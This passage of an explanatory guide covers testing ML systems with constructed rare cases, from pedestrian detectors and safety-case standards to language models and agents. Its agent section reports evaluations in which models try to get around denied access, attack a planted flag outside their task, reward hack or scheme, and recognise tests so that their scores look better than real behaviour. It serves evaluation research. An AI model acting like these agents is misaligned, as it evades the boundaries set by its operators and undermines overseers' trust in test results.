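Developers and testers can also agree on a measure of success that doesn't match what the car needs. In the invented example, the overlap between the detector's box and the child's labelled box has to be at least half of their combined area. The label covers the whole child, including any part behind a parked car. If the lower half of the child is hidden and the detector draws a box around the upper half only, the overlap is exactly half, so the detection counts as a success.

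Suppose the car estimates distance from the bottom edge of the box, assuming the child's feet touch the road there. With the camera from the earlier example, the feet of a child 25 metres away should appear 67 pixels below the horizon. The bottom of this box is only 41 pixels below it, so the car calculates a distance of about 41 metres. If the car waits to brake until the estimate falls to its stopping distance of 24 metres, the child will be about 15 metres away and the car will hit them. A developer who trains the detector to meet the overlap rule and a tester who scores it by the same rule would both miss the problem.

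Paterson and colleagues face a similar problem with the combined score for their stop-sign detector. They suggest using the development data to show that a box below the required score also violates the limit on position errors. For safety, the team needs to show the reverse, that every box violating the limit also falls below the required score. Otherwise a box could reach that score and still be in the wrong place. The team should also repeat the check on verification data, because the relation between the two measures may change for distant or partly hidden signs.

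The Tempe crash shows how much the choice of measure can matter. A test that measured only whether the sensors detected an object in time would have counted the crash as a success, because they detected the woman more than five seconds before the impact. But the car also needed to classify her consistently enough to predict where she was going.

### Independent data that meet the same requirements

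AMLAS calls for verification data that are independent of development, but the 2021 guidance also applies one set of data requirements to all three datasets. Hawkins and colleagues want the degree of independence to match how critical the model is, and they expect a log of the steps taken to keep the verification data from the developers. For a medical model, the data could come from different hospitals, and the testers from a different team or even a different organisation. But if an outside team in another hospital follows the same incomplete requirements, its data can have the same gap.

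The two demands also conflict in practice. A balance requirement might call for equal numbers of every kind of road sign, but a verification set that concentrates on difficult cases, such as obscured stop signs in fog, would not be balanced.

Paterson and colleagues resolve part of this conflict in the 2025 version. Verification data must still be accurate and relevant to the specified operating environment, but "does not need to be balanced or complete". However, they still claim in the outline of their safety argument that all three datasets meet the data requirements, including completeness and balance. A team that follows the outline should therefore state that verification data is exempt from these two.

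The developers and testers should share their labelling rules, but the testers should choose their own cases. If the developers label the whole child and the testers label only the visible part, the detector will fail for a reason unrelated to safety.

The new wording still ties the verification data to the *specified* operating environment. If the specification leaves out snow, testers can follow it exactly and include no snow in the data.

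### Checking the requirements is a separate task

Some engineers would reply that this is how verification is supposed to work. Verification checks whether a model meets its stated requirements, and validation checks whether those requirements are right. If testers made up their own requirements, developers couldn't tell from a failure whether they had built what they were asked to build. On this view, a pass on the pedestrian test shows only that the model meets the stated requirements, and someone else has to judge whether the 5% limit and the list of conditions are adequate.

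In AMLAS, the safety argument for the model rests on the explicit assumption that the requirements passed down from the whole system are correct. Hawkins and colleagues say the safety case for the whole system should support this assumption with a full argument and evidence. A separate activity uses methods such as expert review or simulation to check whether the team has properly translated those requirements into terms that suit machine learning.

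This is a good reply to the problem of a missing hazard, as long as somebody does the other task. It also applies to a poor measure of success, which the review of the translated requirements ought to catch. It doesn't deal with a shared generator or repeated feedback. In those cases the requirement may be adequate, for example that the detector must miss at most 5% of children. Verification itself still fails, because a detector that has learned to find pasted children or has adapted to 30 particular streets can pass the test without meeting the requirement.

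Validation also has to continue after the model is released. Paterson and colleagues describe a team that had applied AMLAS to a system that helps doctors diagnose prostate cancer. During deployment, hazards emerged that nobody had identified at the design stage. In one, the system correctly classified a case as cancer but marked too little of the tissue on its map. A test that counted only correct classifications would have recorded a success. The team had to re-evaluate its original hazard analysis.

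### What each remedy can fix

No single remedy deals with all four problems.

| Remedy | Missing hazard | Same generator | Repeated feedback | Poor measure of success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate hazard analysis | Yes, if the analysts use other sources | No | No | Partly, if they also review what counts as a success |
| Second generator | No, if it follows the same specification | Yes, if its flaws are different | No, once developers have seen its results | No |
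| Real incidents held back | Partly, for hazards that have already occurred | Yes | Only until developers have seen the results | Partly, if the team looks at what would have happened next |
| Limited access to the test | No | No | Yes | No |

A separate hazard analysis is done by people who did not write the requirements and who list what could go wrong before reading them. They should also use different sources, since a second team working from the same accident records may produce the same list. In Tempe, the operators would have been a good source because they met jaywalkers all the time. After the crash, Uber set up a safety department and made its operational safety and training teams independent of the development and testing teams. Such independence makes it easier to raise an objection, but it doesn't guarantee that anyone will think of the missing hazard.

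A second generator has to differ from the developers' tool in ways that matter to the model. Two programs that compute fog from the same formula are hardly independent, even if different companies wrote them. Mintun and colleagues recommend treating similar alterations with as much caution as identical ones. They also suggest splitting the types of alteration into two dissimilar groups, one for developing the model and one for the final test. A model can learn an alteration from a few examples, so the testers should keep every image from their second generator away from the developers.

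If the two generators give different results, the team knows something is wrong but not what. Suppose the pedestrian detector misses 2% of pasted children and 15% of child-sized dummies on a test track. It may have learned to recognise the pasting, or the dummies may not look enough like children. Running the detector on the team's closed-road pictures of real children behind a parked car could show which, if the developers have not trained it on them. Even if the results match, both tests may be too easy.

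Real incidents avoid the generator problem because no tool made them. But the team has only 4, too few to reliably reveal even a high miss rate. As the fleet records more, the team can reserve some for the final test. It should select them by what happened on the road, such as hard braking or an operator taking control, and not only by searching for scenes that match the specification. At Uber, operators who took over could mark the event as potentially hazardous, whatever had caused it. A collection of such events could include hazards that nobody had listed, but it would leave out any that the operators failed to notice.

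Limiting the developers' access to the test images takes little work at first. The testers agree in advance how many times the developers may submit a version, report results by condition without showing the images, and replace the images after each failed test. The work increases later because every new attempt needs new source scenes. The team has only 4 real incidents and can't replace them, so it should run the detector on them only once, after the developers have finished.

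## Adding rare cases to tests of language models and agents

Testers of language models also add rare cases to existing data. Text is much easier to edit than a photograph, because changing a few words can turn a routine message into an emergency, and there is no lighting or edges to match. It is harder to confirm the right answer for the edited text and to keep the model from noticing that it is being tested. The same applies to agents, which are language models that act through tools, for example by running commands or sending emails.

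### Templates and minimal edits

Ribeiro, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *Beyond Accuracy*, adapted the idea from software testing in a method called CheckList. Testers list the language abilities a model needs and use templates to generate many short cases for each. In a user study, people with CheckList wrote twice as many tests as people without it and found almost three times as many bugs.

*Multimodal Deep Learning* (2023) describes CheckList's three types of test. A minimum functionality test is a set of simple examples of one behaviour. An invariance test changes the input in a way that should not affect the answer, and a directional expectation test changes it in a way that should alter the answer in a known direction.

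*Evaluating Models' Local Decision Boundaries via Contrast Sets* (2020) defines a contrast set as a sample of cases very close to an existing test case, each with its own correct answer. A model is consistent on the set only if it gets every case right.

Suppose, as an invented example, that a team is testing a health assistant and has a recorded message about a headache. It makes two edits:

| Version (invented) | Message | Right answer |
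|---|---|---|
| Recorded | "I've had a bad headache since yesterday. It built up over the afternoon. Should I see a doctor?" | Rest and a painkiller, and a doctor if it lasts or gets worse |
| Rare emergency | "I've had a bad headache since yesterday. It reached its worst within a minute. Should I see a doctor?" | Go to an emergency department now |
| Control edit | "I've had a bad headache since yesterday. It built up over the evening. Should I see a doctor?" | Same as for the recorded message |

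A severe headache that peaks within a minute can be a sign of bleeding around the brain, so doctors treat it as an emergency until they have ruled that out. Suppose a team writes many sets of three questions about headaches, and only the second version in each set describes one that needs emergency care. An assistant that sends everyone to hospital would pass the second version and fail the other two. The team can also measure consistency, the share of sets in which the assistant gets all three versions right. If the assistant is right on 90% of each version, its consistency could be anywhere from 70% to 90%, depending on how often its errors fall in the same sets. The team should therefore report both its accuracy on each version and its consistency.

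A doctor should write the correct answers before seeing the assistant's. The team also needs to ask whether a real patient would write the edited message that way. Someone with a sudden, terrible headache might send three misspelled words and leave out how fast it came on. A minimal edit keeps the calm tone of the original message, so the test case may well be easier than a real one.

### Inserting a hazard into an agent's task

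Testers can take a recorded agent task, keep everything up to a chosen point, and insert the hazardous condition there, such as an error message or a file the agent should not open. They discard the later steps, because those responded to a different situation, and let the model continue from the inserted condition.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes a test in which each run starts just after the model meets a barrier in a workplace task, such as a denied access request. The model should respect the barrier. At the highest reasoning setting, the earlier model GPT-5.6 Sol looked for a way around it in 64% of runs and Astra in 19%. OpenAI built the test after Astra had finished training, so Astra could not have learned these cases. Most of the situations are low-stakes, and the test leaves out safeguards that might have stopped the model in real use.

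Every run begins at a barrier, so these figures are not failure rates for ordinary work. Monitoring of real use gives much smaller numbers: Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 reports attempts to get around restrictions or gain illegitimate access in fewer than 0.01% of the completions that Anthropic monitored internally. That figure covers a different model and mix of behaviour, so it can't be used to convert the 19% into a rate for ordinary work.

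A second test changes the environment of an existing benchmark, ExploitGym, in which a model has to break into a computer system and retrieve a hidden string called a flag. OpenAI took some of the hardest problems and planted another flag in the software that runs the test, where the model has no legitimate reason to look. Sol mounted a substantial attack on the planted flag in 55.4% of runs. Astra never did, and it solved the assigned problem legitimately in 1.3% of runs.

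OpenAI warns that a rate of zero on this test does not show that Astra would respect every boundary. The test has only two planted services, and more runs on them would add little, just as more variants of the same 30 streets would add little.

The way testers choose cases can also favor the newer model. OpenAI's fixed set of jailbreak prompts, which try to get a model to answer requests it would normally refuse, came from attacker models instructed to defeat past GPT models. OpenAI says the lower scores of those older models are therefore expected. The same bias arose in the earlier example, where a team kept only the images that detector A had missed.

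OpenAI also simulated Astra's use on more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, which it had not selected to be dangerous. Astra received about 53% fewer flags for more serious misbehaviour than Sol. Astra also behaved better in the constructed tests, with a drop of 70% in the barrier test and 100% in the planted flag test. These figures need not match, because they measure different behaviours, but a developer would still have three very different estimates of how much risk the new model removes.

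### Replaying ordinary conversations

The simulation builds on a method that Williams, Sheahan and colleagues tested on ChatGPT in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*. They sampled recorded conversations with an older model, removed its last reply and had the new model write a replacement. Another language model, the grader, then checked each reply for 20 kinds of misbehaviour. After release, they ran the same grader on real conversations with the new model to compare the forecast with the outcome. The study covered about 1.3 million conversations.

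The forecasts in OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) were typically fairly close, with a median error of a factor of 1.5. If the true rate were 10 in 100,000, a forecast with that error would be 15 or 6.7 in 100,000. Replay also predicted the direction of change much better than deliberately difficult prompts, which OpenAI had collected because they had caused trouble before. Among types of forbidden content whose rate changed by at least half, replay was right in 12 of 13 cases, compared with 7 of 13 for the difficult prompts.

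However, assuming that the rates would stay the same as the previous model's took much less work and did nearly as well. For GPT-5.4, this forecast was closer than replay in 9 of the 20 categories, and replay was not better on average. Replay helped mainly where the rates did change, and it was closer in 8 of those 11 categories.

The worst forecast concerned "calculator hacking", in which the model uses its browser as a calculator while presenting this as a search. Williams and colleagues predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, but the actual figure was 35.2, or 21 times as many. As a control, like the re-pasted child, they had GPT-5.4 replay its own conversations, and found that most of the large errors came from the replay system. Without those errors, the worst forecast would have been off by a factor of about 2.5.

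Agents are harder to replay, because each step depends on files and websites that may have changed, and it would be dangerous to let an unreleased model act on live systems. Williams and colleagues had another language model imitate the tools' replies. A judge, also a language model, then saw a real continuation and a simulated one and had to pick the real one. At first the judge chose wrongly only 11.6% of the time. The figure rose to 49.5%, close to the 50% expected from guessing, after they gave the simulator the original record, the code as it stood at the time, a database of past tool replies and read-only access to network services.

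Replay alone rarely turns up a rare hazard. OpenAI says that in its experiments replay can't measure behaviours that occur less than once in 200,000 messages. If a failure occurs once in 10 million conversations, replaying 1 million has about a 10% chance of including it. Testers still have to construct such cases, and a constructed case can look like a test to the model.

### When a model recognises the test

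A language model can reason about traces left by editing as well as react to them. During an automated assessment, Claude Sonnet 4.5 replied, "I think you're testing me". According to Fortune (2025), similar remarks appeared in about 13% of the transcripts, especially when the scenario was strange. If a model behaves better when it has noticed a test, its score will be too good.

Williams and colleagues measured recognition in three ways, all with GPT-5.2. They gave complete records to a separate run of the model and asked it whether each came from a test or real use. They also searched the model's written reasoning for statements that it was in an alignment test (a test of whether it behaves as intended) and for any reasoning about graders or oversight.

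| Source of the records | Classified as a test | Reasoning mentions an alignment test | Reasoning about grading or oversight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real conversations | 5.38% | 0.018% | 0.12% |
| Replayed conversations | 5.12% | 0.007% | 0.076% |
| Tests for scheming | 99.99% | 26.80% | 61.87% |
| Tests for reward hacking | 100% | 1.20% | 76.03% |
| SWE-Bench, a coding test | 100% | 0% | 29.06% |

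Scheming here means covertly working against the people in charge, and reward hacking means getting a good score without properly doing the task. The first column shows only that the record contained enough information to spot a test. The model may not have used that information while working. In the reward hacking tests, every record was recognisable as a test, but the model mentioned an alignment test in only 1.2% of them. Much of the recognition came from obvious signs such as exam-style questions. Some real conversations in which users wanted help with school assignments looked like tests for the same reason.

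The low recognition rates for replayed conversations apply only to unedited conversations. A team that inserts a sudden headache or a denied request has to measure recognition again, because the insertion itself may reveal that the conversation is a test.

Researchers disagree more about how much it matters that models recognise tests than about whether they can. In *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight*, Schoen and Nitishinskaya (2026) say that this recognition has already influenced the results of alignment tests. The OpenAI version of their post cites work on Claude Sonnet 4.5 and OpenAI's o3. In June 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude Sonnet 5 mentioned tests significantly more often than earlier models, and that tests could largely be distinguished from real use by its internal activity. Anthropic had so far seen only modest effects on behaviour.

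Even a moderate effect can change whether a model passes. Suppose an agent breaks a rule in 10% of runs when it has not recognised a test and in 2% when it has. If it recognises 60% of the constructed cases, the measured rate is 0.4 × 10% + 0.6 × 2% = 5.2%, about half the rate in real use. Discarding the runs in which the model mentioned a test doesn't reliably fix this, because the model may have recognised others without mentioning it, and the remaining cases may be less unusual than the discarded ones.

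Measurements can also conflict. In *Claude Opus 4.8*, thezvi notes that the model mentioned tests more often than recent models did on Anthropic's own measure, while data from Petri, Anthropic's auditing tool, suggested the opposite. Anthropic seemed confident that the Petri result was wrong.

### Making constructed cases more realistic

Petri shows both the convenience and the weakness of constructed cases, because its auditor, a language model, can produce them quickly but also has to invent the surroundings. Testers write a short seed instruction describing what to investigate, and the auditor builds a scenario and converses with the model being tested. Anthropic tested 14 models with 111 such instructions and elicited behaviour such as deception and cooperation with misuse. Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (2026) added 70 scenarios and measures to make it harder for models to recognise that they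 are being tested.

Researchers in a fellowship programme at Anthropic replaced some of the invented parts by giving the auditor instructions, tool definitions and code from real products. In audits for reward hacking, the share of comparisons in which the constructed record was judged more realistic rose from 4.6% to 32.8%. The rate of reward hacking did not change significantly.

This could mean that recognition has little effect on reward hacking. But the constructed records still won only 32.8% of comparisons, so the model may have recognised most of them both before and after. The experiment can't distinguish between these explanations.

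Improving the wording alone achieved less. *Tools to generate realistic prompts help surprisingly little with Petri audit realism* describes giving the auditor more natural user messages in audits for sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). Individual messages became more realistic, but full conversations were no harder to tell from real ones. The remaining clues were the harmful scenario and the unnatural way the conversation developed.

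In a test of a rare hazard, the hazard itself is a clue that the model is being tested, and the testers can't remove it. The model should judge the constructed cases to be tests about as often as it does real cases of the same kind, rather than never. A real emergency can also look like a test, and the model's behaviour matters then too.

A control edit can show whether the model recognises a test by the hazard itself or by the way it was inserted. In the invented agent test, the team could insert a denied request in half of the runs and a harmless message in the same place in the other half. If the model recognises 40% of the first group as tests and 5% of the second, it is reacting to the hazard. If it recognises 40% of both, the insertion is probably clumsy, and the team should repair it before counting any failures.

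### One model family as writer, subject and grader

Language models often write the cases, answer them and grade the answers. In one experiment in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) had Claude 3.5 Sonnet write the questions and 100,000 sets of instructions for an assistant, then tested the same model on them. Williams and colleagues used GPT-5 Thinking to grade replies from GPT-5 models. In their agent experiment, GPT-5.4 simulated the tools that GPT-5.5 called, and a judge based on GPT-5.4 decided whether the result looked real.

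A shared writer causes the same problem as the shared generator described earlier. A shared grader adds another problem, because it may have the same gaps in knowledge as the model it grades. If the invented health assistant does not treat a sudden headache as an emergency, a grader from the same model family may mark its advice to take a painkiller as correct.

Suppose the assistant gives dangerous advice in 60 of 600 constructed emergencies, or 10%. A grader that overlooks a tenth of these errors would report 54, or 9%. If the grader has the same gap in knowledge as the assistant and overlooks half of the errors, it would report 30, or 5%. The assistant would then pass a 5% limit, although its actual error rate is twice that.

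The good forecasts from replay are weak evidence about the size of this effect, because Williams and colleagues used the same graders for the forecast and for the real outcome. If a grader missed half of all misbehaviour both times, the forecast could match the measured outcome perfectly while both were half the true rate. They validated the graders beforehand, but say the graders may be imperfect.

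The near-perfect 49.5% result for simulated tools has a similar weakness. Williams and colleagues tuned the instructions for the simulator and the judge in turn over eight rounds, with GPT-5.4 in both roles. A person or a different model might detect flaws that this judge misses.

There is some evidence that what a grader can see affects the result. On public conversations, the average error of the forecasts for misaligned behaviour was a factor of 2.5 when graders could read the model's reasoning and 3.1 when they couldn't, although the difference was not statistically significant. The experiment didn't vary which family the grader belonged to, so it can't measure the overlap.

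A team can measure the overlap on its own cases. Two model families would each write half of the emergencies and grade all the answers, and doctors would grade a random sample without seeing the models' grades. If the doctors find 20 dangerous answers and the grader from the assistant's family flagged 10 of them, its detection rate is 50%, with a 95% interval from about 27% to 73%. That interval is wide, but it is enough to show that the grader misses a substantial share. Comparing each grader's results on the two halves would show whether they also depend on which family wrote the emergencies.

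OpenAI tested Astra on a fixed set of jailbreak prompts, half of which came from an attacker that OpenAI had not used to make training data. This checked whether Astra had merely learned to resist one attacker's style.

### Extrapolating from ordinary queries

Jones and colleagues estimate the risk of rare harmful replies without constructing a special hazard. A language model can give different replies to the same query, so a query that gets a safe reply today may get a harmful one in 1 of 10,000 attempts. This chance, the elicitation probability, contains more information than a single reply. The researchers measure it for a modest number of queries and estimate how high it will be for the worst query in a much larger set.

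Let Q(n) be the elicitation probability that only one query in n exceeds. Their method assumes that for large n

−ln Q(n) = C × n^(−γ)

where C and γ are constants fitted to the ten highest values in the test. Suppose that Q is 1 in a million for n = 100 and 1 in 10,000 for n = 1,000. Written as powers of ten, the exponent has gone from −6 to −4, so it shrinks by a third each time n grows tenfold. The next values are −2.67 and −1.78. Among 100,000 queries, the worst would therefore produce the harmful reply in about 1 of 60 attempts, although the test itself may not have produced a single one.

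The forecast is sensitive to small errors in those few highest values. If the second measurement had been 1 in 30,000, the forecast for 100,000 queries would be about 1 in 300.

Jones and colleagues tried this on requests for instructions to make 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They used 900 queries to forecast the worst case among 90,000, and 86% of these forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. Across all test sizes, 72% were. Underestimating is the more dangerous error, and their method did so 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a bell curve to all the scores.

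Most of these tests measured the probability of one particular harmful sentence, which takes little computation. Jones and colleagues also ran a smaller test that counted any reply containing a telltale keyword. In 75% of cases in that test, they correctly predicted whether the worst query would produce such a reply more than half the time.

They also found that the total risk can be high even if no single query is very dangerous. If each of 10,000 queries has a 1 in 10,000 chance of getting a harmful reply, the chance of at least one harmful reply is 63%.

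The method relies on the test queries coming from the same distribution as the deployment queries. Jones and colleagues did not study what happens when the distributions differ, and they note that attackers may adapt and users may find new uses. They checked deployments at most a thousand times larger than the test, while a real one may involve billions of queries. Extrapolating that far assumes the curve keeps its shape.

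*Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (Wu and Hilton, 2024) compares two other ways to estimate the probability of a rare output. Importance sampling, described earlier, searches for inputs that produce the output and corrects for how rarely those inputs occur. The other method extrapolates from the model's internal scores for possible outputs. Importance sampling did better, and both methods beat running the model on random inputs. However, the tests used small models and inputs with a formally specified distribution, and nobody has such a distribution for real patients' messages.

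For the hypothetical health assistant, extrapolation could fail if none of the sampled messages described a sudden headache. The ten highest values would then come from other kinds of messages, and the fitted curve would contain no information about this emergency. Constructed cases test the emergency directly but don't show how often it occurs.

The team can get that figure by searching its records. Suppose it finds 30 conversations about sudden headaches among 1 million, and the assistant fails on 8% of the constructed messages. If the constructed messages are as hard as the real ones, the team would expect about 2.4 failures per million conversations. It can check this by replaying the 30 real conversations, but only roughly, because an assistant with a true failure rate of 8% would still get all 30 right about 8% of the time.

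## What an assessor should ask to see

An assessor is someone outside the test team who has to accept or reject its test, such as a regulator, a customer or a safety engineer in another department. An assessor can accept the test and still reject the model, for example if the pedestrian team's test is sound but shows that the detector misses too many children under oncoming headlights.

The assessor wasn't there when the team made its 600 images, so the decision depends on the team's records. AMLAS includes five relevant records.

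### The five records

Hawkins and colleagues describe in general terms what each record should contain. The last column applies this to the invented example.

| Record | General contents | For the pedestrian detector |
|---|---|---|
| Justification of the data requirements | Why data that meet these requirements are enough for the safety requirement | Why the child stands 25 to 50 metres away, why there are four cells, why 30 streets are enough |
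| Data generation log | Decisions about collecting, processing and augmenting the data, with reasons | Street, date, cut-out, software version and settings for each image |
| Data validation results | Checks of the data against the requirements, and reasons for accepting any shortfall | Blind review, agreement between reviewers, control edits, rejected images |
| Verification log | The tests, the reasons for choosing them, their settings, and how the team kept the data from the developers | The pass mark and its date, who had access to the images, how many versions the developers submitted |
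| Test results | Results for every safety requirement, by condition and combination of conditions | Misses by cell and street, false alarms on the source scenes, the 4 real frames on their own |

The diagrams in the 2025 version by Paterson and colleagues label the fourth record "verification data justification", so an assessor may see either name.

The best way to check the generation log is to pick some images at random and have the team remake them from it. Hawkins and colleagues say a team using a simulator should record the simulator's configuration so that someone can repeat the run, and they note that the simulator may need separate approval. The same reasoning applies to pasting software and generative models. With a diffusion model, the team can remake an image only if it saved the random seed, the number that determines the starting noise. If the team can't remake an image, it also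 can't make a control version that leaves out the child.

A small random sample is enough to find a widespread fault. If 60 of the 600 images have a wrong label or an incomplete log entry, a sample of 30 will include at least one of them about 96% of the time. If only 6 images are faulty, the chance falls to about 27%.

The team should report how it settled disagreements about labels along with its validation results. Hawkins and colleagues cite a study in which the same model made 30% fewer errors when researchers used labels that three retina specialists had settled among themselves instead of the specialists' majority vote. A difference that large could easily determine whether a model meets a 5% limit.

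The assessor should also look at the dates in the verification log. Hawkins and colleagues allow a team to add verification data when test results don't show whether the model meets its requirement. In their example, a model that predicts stopping distances is safe at every tested value except three, and the team gathers more data around those points. Adding data is reasonable, but a team that keeps adding streets until its detector passes gives the detector more chances to pass by luck. The log should show that the team decided how many streets to add before it saw the new results.

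### The verification argument, claim by claim

In AMLAS, a safety case is a tree of claims with evidence at the bottom. The top claim for verification is that the model satisfies a given safety requirement. Paterson and colleagues break this claim into four further claims for teams that support it by testing. The assessor needs evidence for all four, because strong evidence for one can't make up for a gap in another.

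**Verification is independent of development.** Testers can make derived examples after the developers have finished the model, so the developers can't have trained it on those images. The dates in the two logs are enough to show this.

A new image may show a street that is also in the development data, or may have been made with the same editing software that the developers used. The assessor should therefore compare the coordinates of the recordings in both datasets, since two recordings of the same street will have different file names. The assessor also needs the name and version of the editing tools used by the developers and by those who made the new images.

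**The test data are sufficient to verify the intent of the requirement.** The 2021 guidance left this to the verification log, but the 2025 version makes it a separate claim. Derived examples provide cases that the base dataset lacks.

The requirement is to miss at most 5% of children at 25 to 50 metres, but the intent is that the car doesn't hit a child. Derived examples can't show that the intent is met, however many there are, so the assessor needs three other kinds of evidence. The first is a comparison of real and derived results on similar cases, such as adults at the kerb, to check whether real children are as easy to detect as derived ones. The second is a hazard analysis by someone who didn't write the requirements, to check whether the list of conditions is complete. The third is a test of the detector together with the component that decides when to brake, to check whether a box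 that counts as a correct detection gives the car the right distance.

**The test platform is representative of the operational one.** Hawkins and colleagues include this claim but don't develop it. In an example from Paterson and colleagues, the developers build their stop-sign detector with one software library, but the car runs a lighter one. The lighter library stores the model's weights at lower precision, which may make the detector worse, so the developers have to repeat their verification on the car's hardware.

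Derived images are well suited to comparing the development computer with the car's because the team can run the same files on both. The team should compare the results for each image as well as the totals. For example, if the detector misses 60 images on the development computer and 63 on the car's, with 57 in common, the totals differ by only 3 but the results differ for 9 images.

The files can't test anything that happens before the team loads them, such as how the lens handles glare or how the camera sets its exposure. *Use case application of PD ISO/PAS 8800 for machine learning (ML) components* (Hawkins, 2025) describes a traffic-sign system whose first stage may reject images that are too dark or too noisy and switch the car to a safe state. If testers feed their images straight to the detector, they skip this stage and may count correct detections in images the car would have rejected,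 which are likely to include dusk scenes. The assessor should ask whether the images went through the car's own processing, and should expect to see a few staged tests with the real camera.

An assessor should ask to see results showing that the model meets the requirement. Derived examples can supply a miss rate for each cell, with an upper bound calculated from the number of streets rather than the number of images. They can't show how often the detector will fail in use, because that also depends on how often it encounters the hazard.

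The pedestrian team can't support this claim for any of its four cells. The detector has a confirmed weakness in the two cells with headlights, and the team has too few streets in the two without. If an assessor wrote only "requirement not met", the team would have to guess which problem it has.

### Standards for road vehicles

ISO/PAS 8800 is a specification for the safety of AI in road vehicles. It isn't law, but a customer can make it a condition of a contract. The 2025 paper by Hawkins, which the British standards body BSI published, restates many of the specification's requirements and applies them to a traffic-sign detector.

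The specification requires every test case to have a pass/fail criterion, and the cases together must adequately verify the safety requirements across the system's specified inputs. Testers derive the cases by analysing the requirements, grouping equivalent inputs, testing boundary values, and guessing likely errors from experience. They must also provide evidence that the system has no unintended functions or properties. If a detector reacts to the edge of a cut-out, that seems a clear example of one.

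If the system meets its requirements for only some inputs, the team must report this to the people responsible for the whole vehicle. The pedestrian team would have to report the misses under headlights. The designers could then make the car drive more slowly past parked cars when headlights shine into the camera.

Hawkins's worked case closely follows the stop-sign example from Paterson and colleagues, and also accepts synthetic images for both development and verification. It starts with about 52,000 pictures of German roads. To fill the gaps, the team uses simple formulas for fog and generative AI for glare and rain, and checks a random sample of the AI-generated images. People outside the development team put together the verification set.

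An assessor would need more than the worked case provides. The case gives the model's limit for haze as a level of 0.5, not in metres of visibility, and describes no comparison between the altered verification images and real ones. The requirements that Hawkins lists from ISO/PAS 8800 include no minimum number of cases and no rule for counting 20 variants of one scene. A team could therefore follow them and still treat 600 images of 30 streets as 600 independent cases.

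ISO 21448, also a voluntary standard, deals with hazards that arise when nothing has broken, for example because a camera can't cope with low sun. It classes scenarios as known or unknown, and as hazardous or harmless. The team has to show that the risk from known hazardous scenarios is acceptable, and look for unknown ones until the remaining risk is acceptable too.

Derived examples are mainly useful for known scenarios, because someone has to think of a hazard, such as a child between parked cars, before adding it to the dataset. Randomly combining listed conditions can turn up a few unknown scenarios, but only ones made up of those conditions. An assessor who sees only derived examples should ask what the team did, such as driving in new places or interviewing test drivers, to find hazards that nobody had listed.

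### The EU AI Act and aviation guidance

Article 10 of the European Union's AI Act requires the training, validation and testing data of high-risk systems to be relevant, sufficiently representative and, as far as possible, free of errors and complete for the system's purpose. Developers must also identify gaps in the data and work out how to deal with them.

A rare hazard makes it hard for a single test set to be both representative and complete. A set that represents ordinary driving contains too few children at dusk to cover the hazard properly, and adding enough of them would make it unrepresentative. Under the Act, a combination of datasets may meet the requirements where a single one does not, so a team can keep its base dataset representative and add a separate derived set for completeness.

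Article 10 of the text the EU adopted in 2024 mentions synthetic data only as an alternative to using sensitive personal data when looking for bias. It doesn't rule out derived test examples, and it sets no standard for how realistic they must be or how many a team needs.

These duties don't apply yet. The amending regulation, known as the Digital Omnibus, took effect on 27 July 2026, according to Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026). Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* explains that the new dates cover the part of the Act that contains Article 10. The duties start on 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in Annex III, such as recruitment and credit scoring, and on 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. The Slovenian regulator AKOS also gives the 2027 date in its *Digital Omnibus on Artificial Intelligence*.

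Article 10 won't apply directly to the pedestrian detector even then. Cars and aircraft have their own approval laws, and the Act requires the Commission to take the high-risk requirements into account when it writes new rules under those laws. The Omnibus moves machinery to a similar arrangement, according to SCL's *Council of the EU approves AI Omnibus reforms*. The Commission can also limit how the Act applies where a sector's own law has similar requirements, so an assessor has to check the law for the particular product.

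A 2024 concept paper from the European Union Aviation Safety Agency gives applicants non-binding guidance on machine learning. It recommends separate training, validation and test data that are complete and representative of the operating domain, so a team faces the same conflict over rare hazards.

### Guidance on medical devices in the United States

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) published draft guidance on AI in medical devices in January 2025. Every page has a notice that the recommendations are nonbinding, but they still matter because the agency's reviewers decide whether a device may go on sale.

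The draft recommends that a company relying on synthetic data explain fully how it generated the data and why they are fit for purpose. It also recommends that test data come from different hospitals than the development data, and that the company describe how it kept the test data from the developers. Device labels should give performance figures with confidence intervals.

The draft is unclear about edited images in two ways. FDA describes synthetic data as artificial data that generally contain no real information about individuals, but an X-ray from which testers have erased a collapsed lung still shows a real patient, so it may not count as synthetic. The draft also says that companies should process test data only in ways that are representative of the real data the model will receive. This could rule out an edited X-ray, because no hospital erases diseases from its scans, but it could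 also be read to allow an edit that produces a picture a hospital could have taken. A company that plans to use edited images should describe them as synthetic, justify each kind of edit, and ask FDA before running the test.

An assessor should check whether a final version has replaced the draft. FDA put the final version on an agenda's B-list, the lower of two priority levels. Taylor (2026) reported on 2 October 2026, in *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year*, that AI was among the agency's guidance priorities for fiscal year 2027.

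The agency is considering a different approach for devices that use generative AI, such as the invented health assistant. In August 2026, FDA (2026) issued a discussion paper for comment. The paper has even less force than draft guidance, according to Mondaq's *A US Discussion Paper On How To Regulate Generative AI-enabled Medical Devices* (2026). Under its proposal, a company would first test the device's knowledge and safety behaviour outside the clinic, then confirm that it works under real or clinically representative conditions. Constructed emergencies would fit into the first stage. Options for the second range from replaying real patient data to a full clinical trial.

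### A checklist for the pedestrian test

None of these documents has a ready-made list for derived test examples. For the invented detector, an assessor could ask:

1. Did the team set the 5% limit, the four cells and the definition of a miss before it ran the detector on any of the images?
2. Do the coordinates show that none of the 30 streets is in the development data?
3. Can the team remake any of the 600 images from its log?
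4. Did reviewers who couldn't see the labels or the detector's results find the child in each image?
5. Did the team measure how pasting changes the detector's results on real children?
6. Did the images go through the car's own processing, on the car's own computer?
7. Do the results include the misses in each cell, the number of streets, the upper bounds and the false alarms on the same streets without a child?
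8. Has someone outside the team listed hazards that the test leaves out?

The team might answer the fifth question in either of these ways:

| Verdict | Entry in the validation results (invented) |
|---|---|
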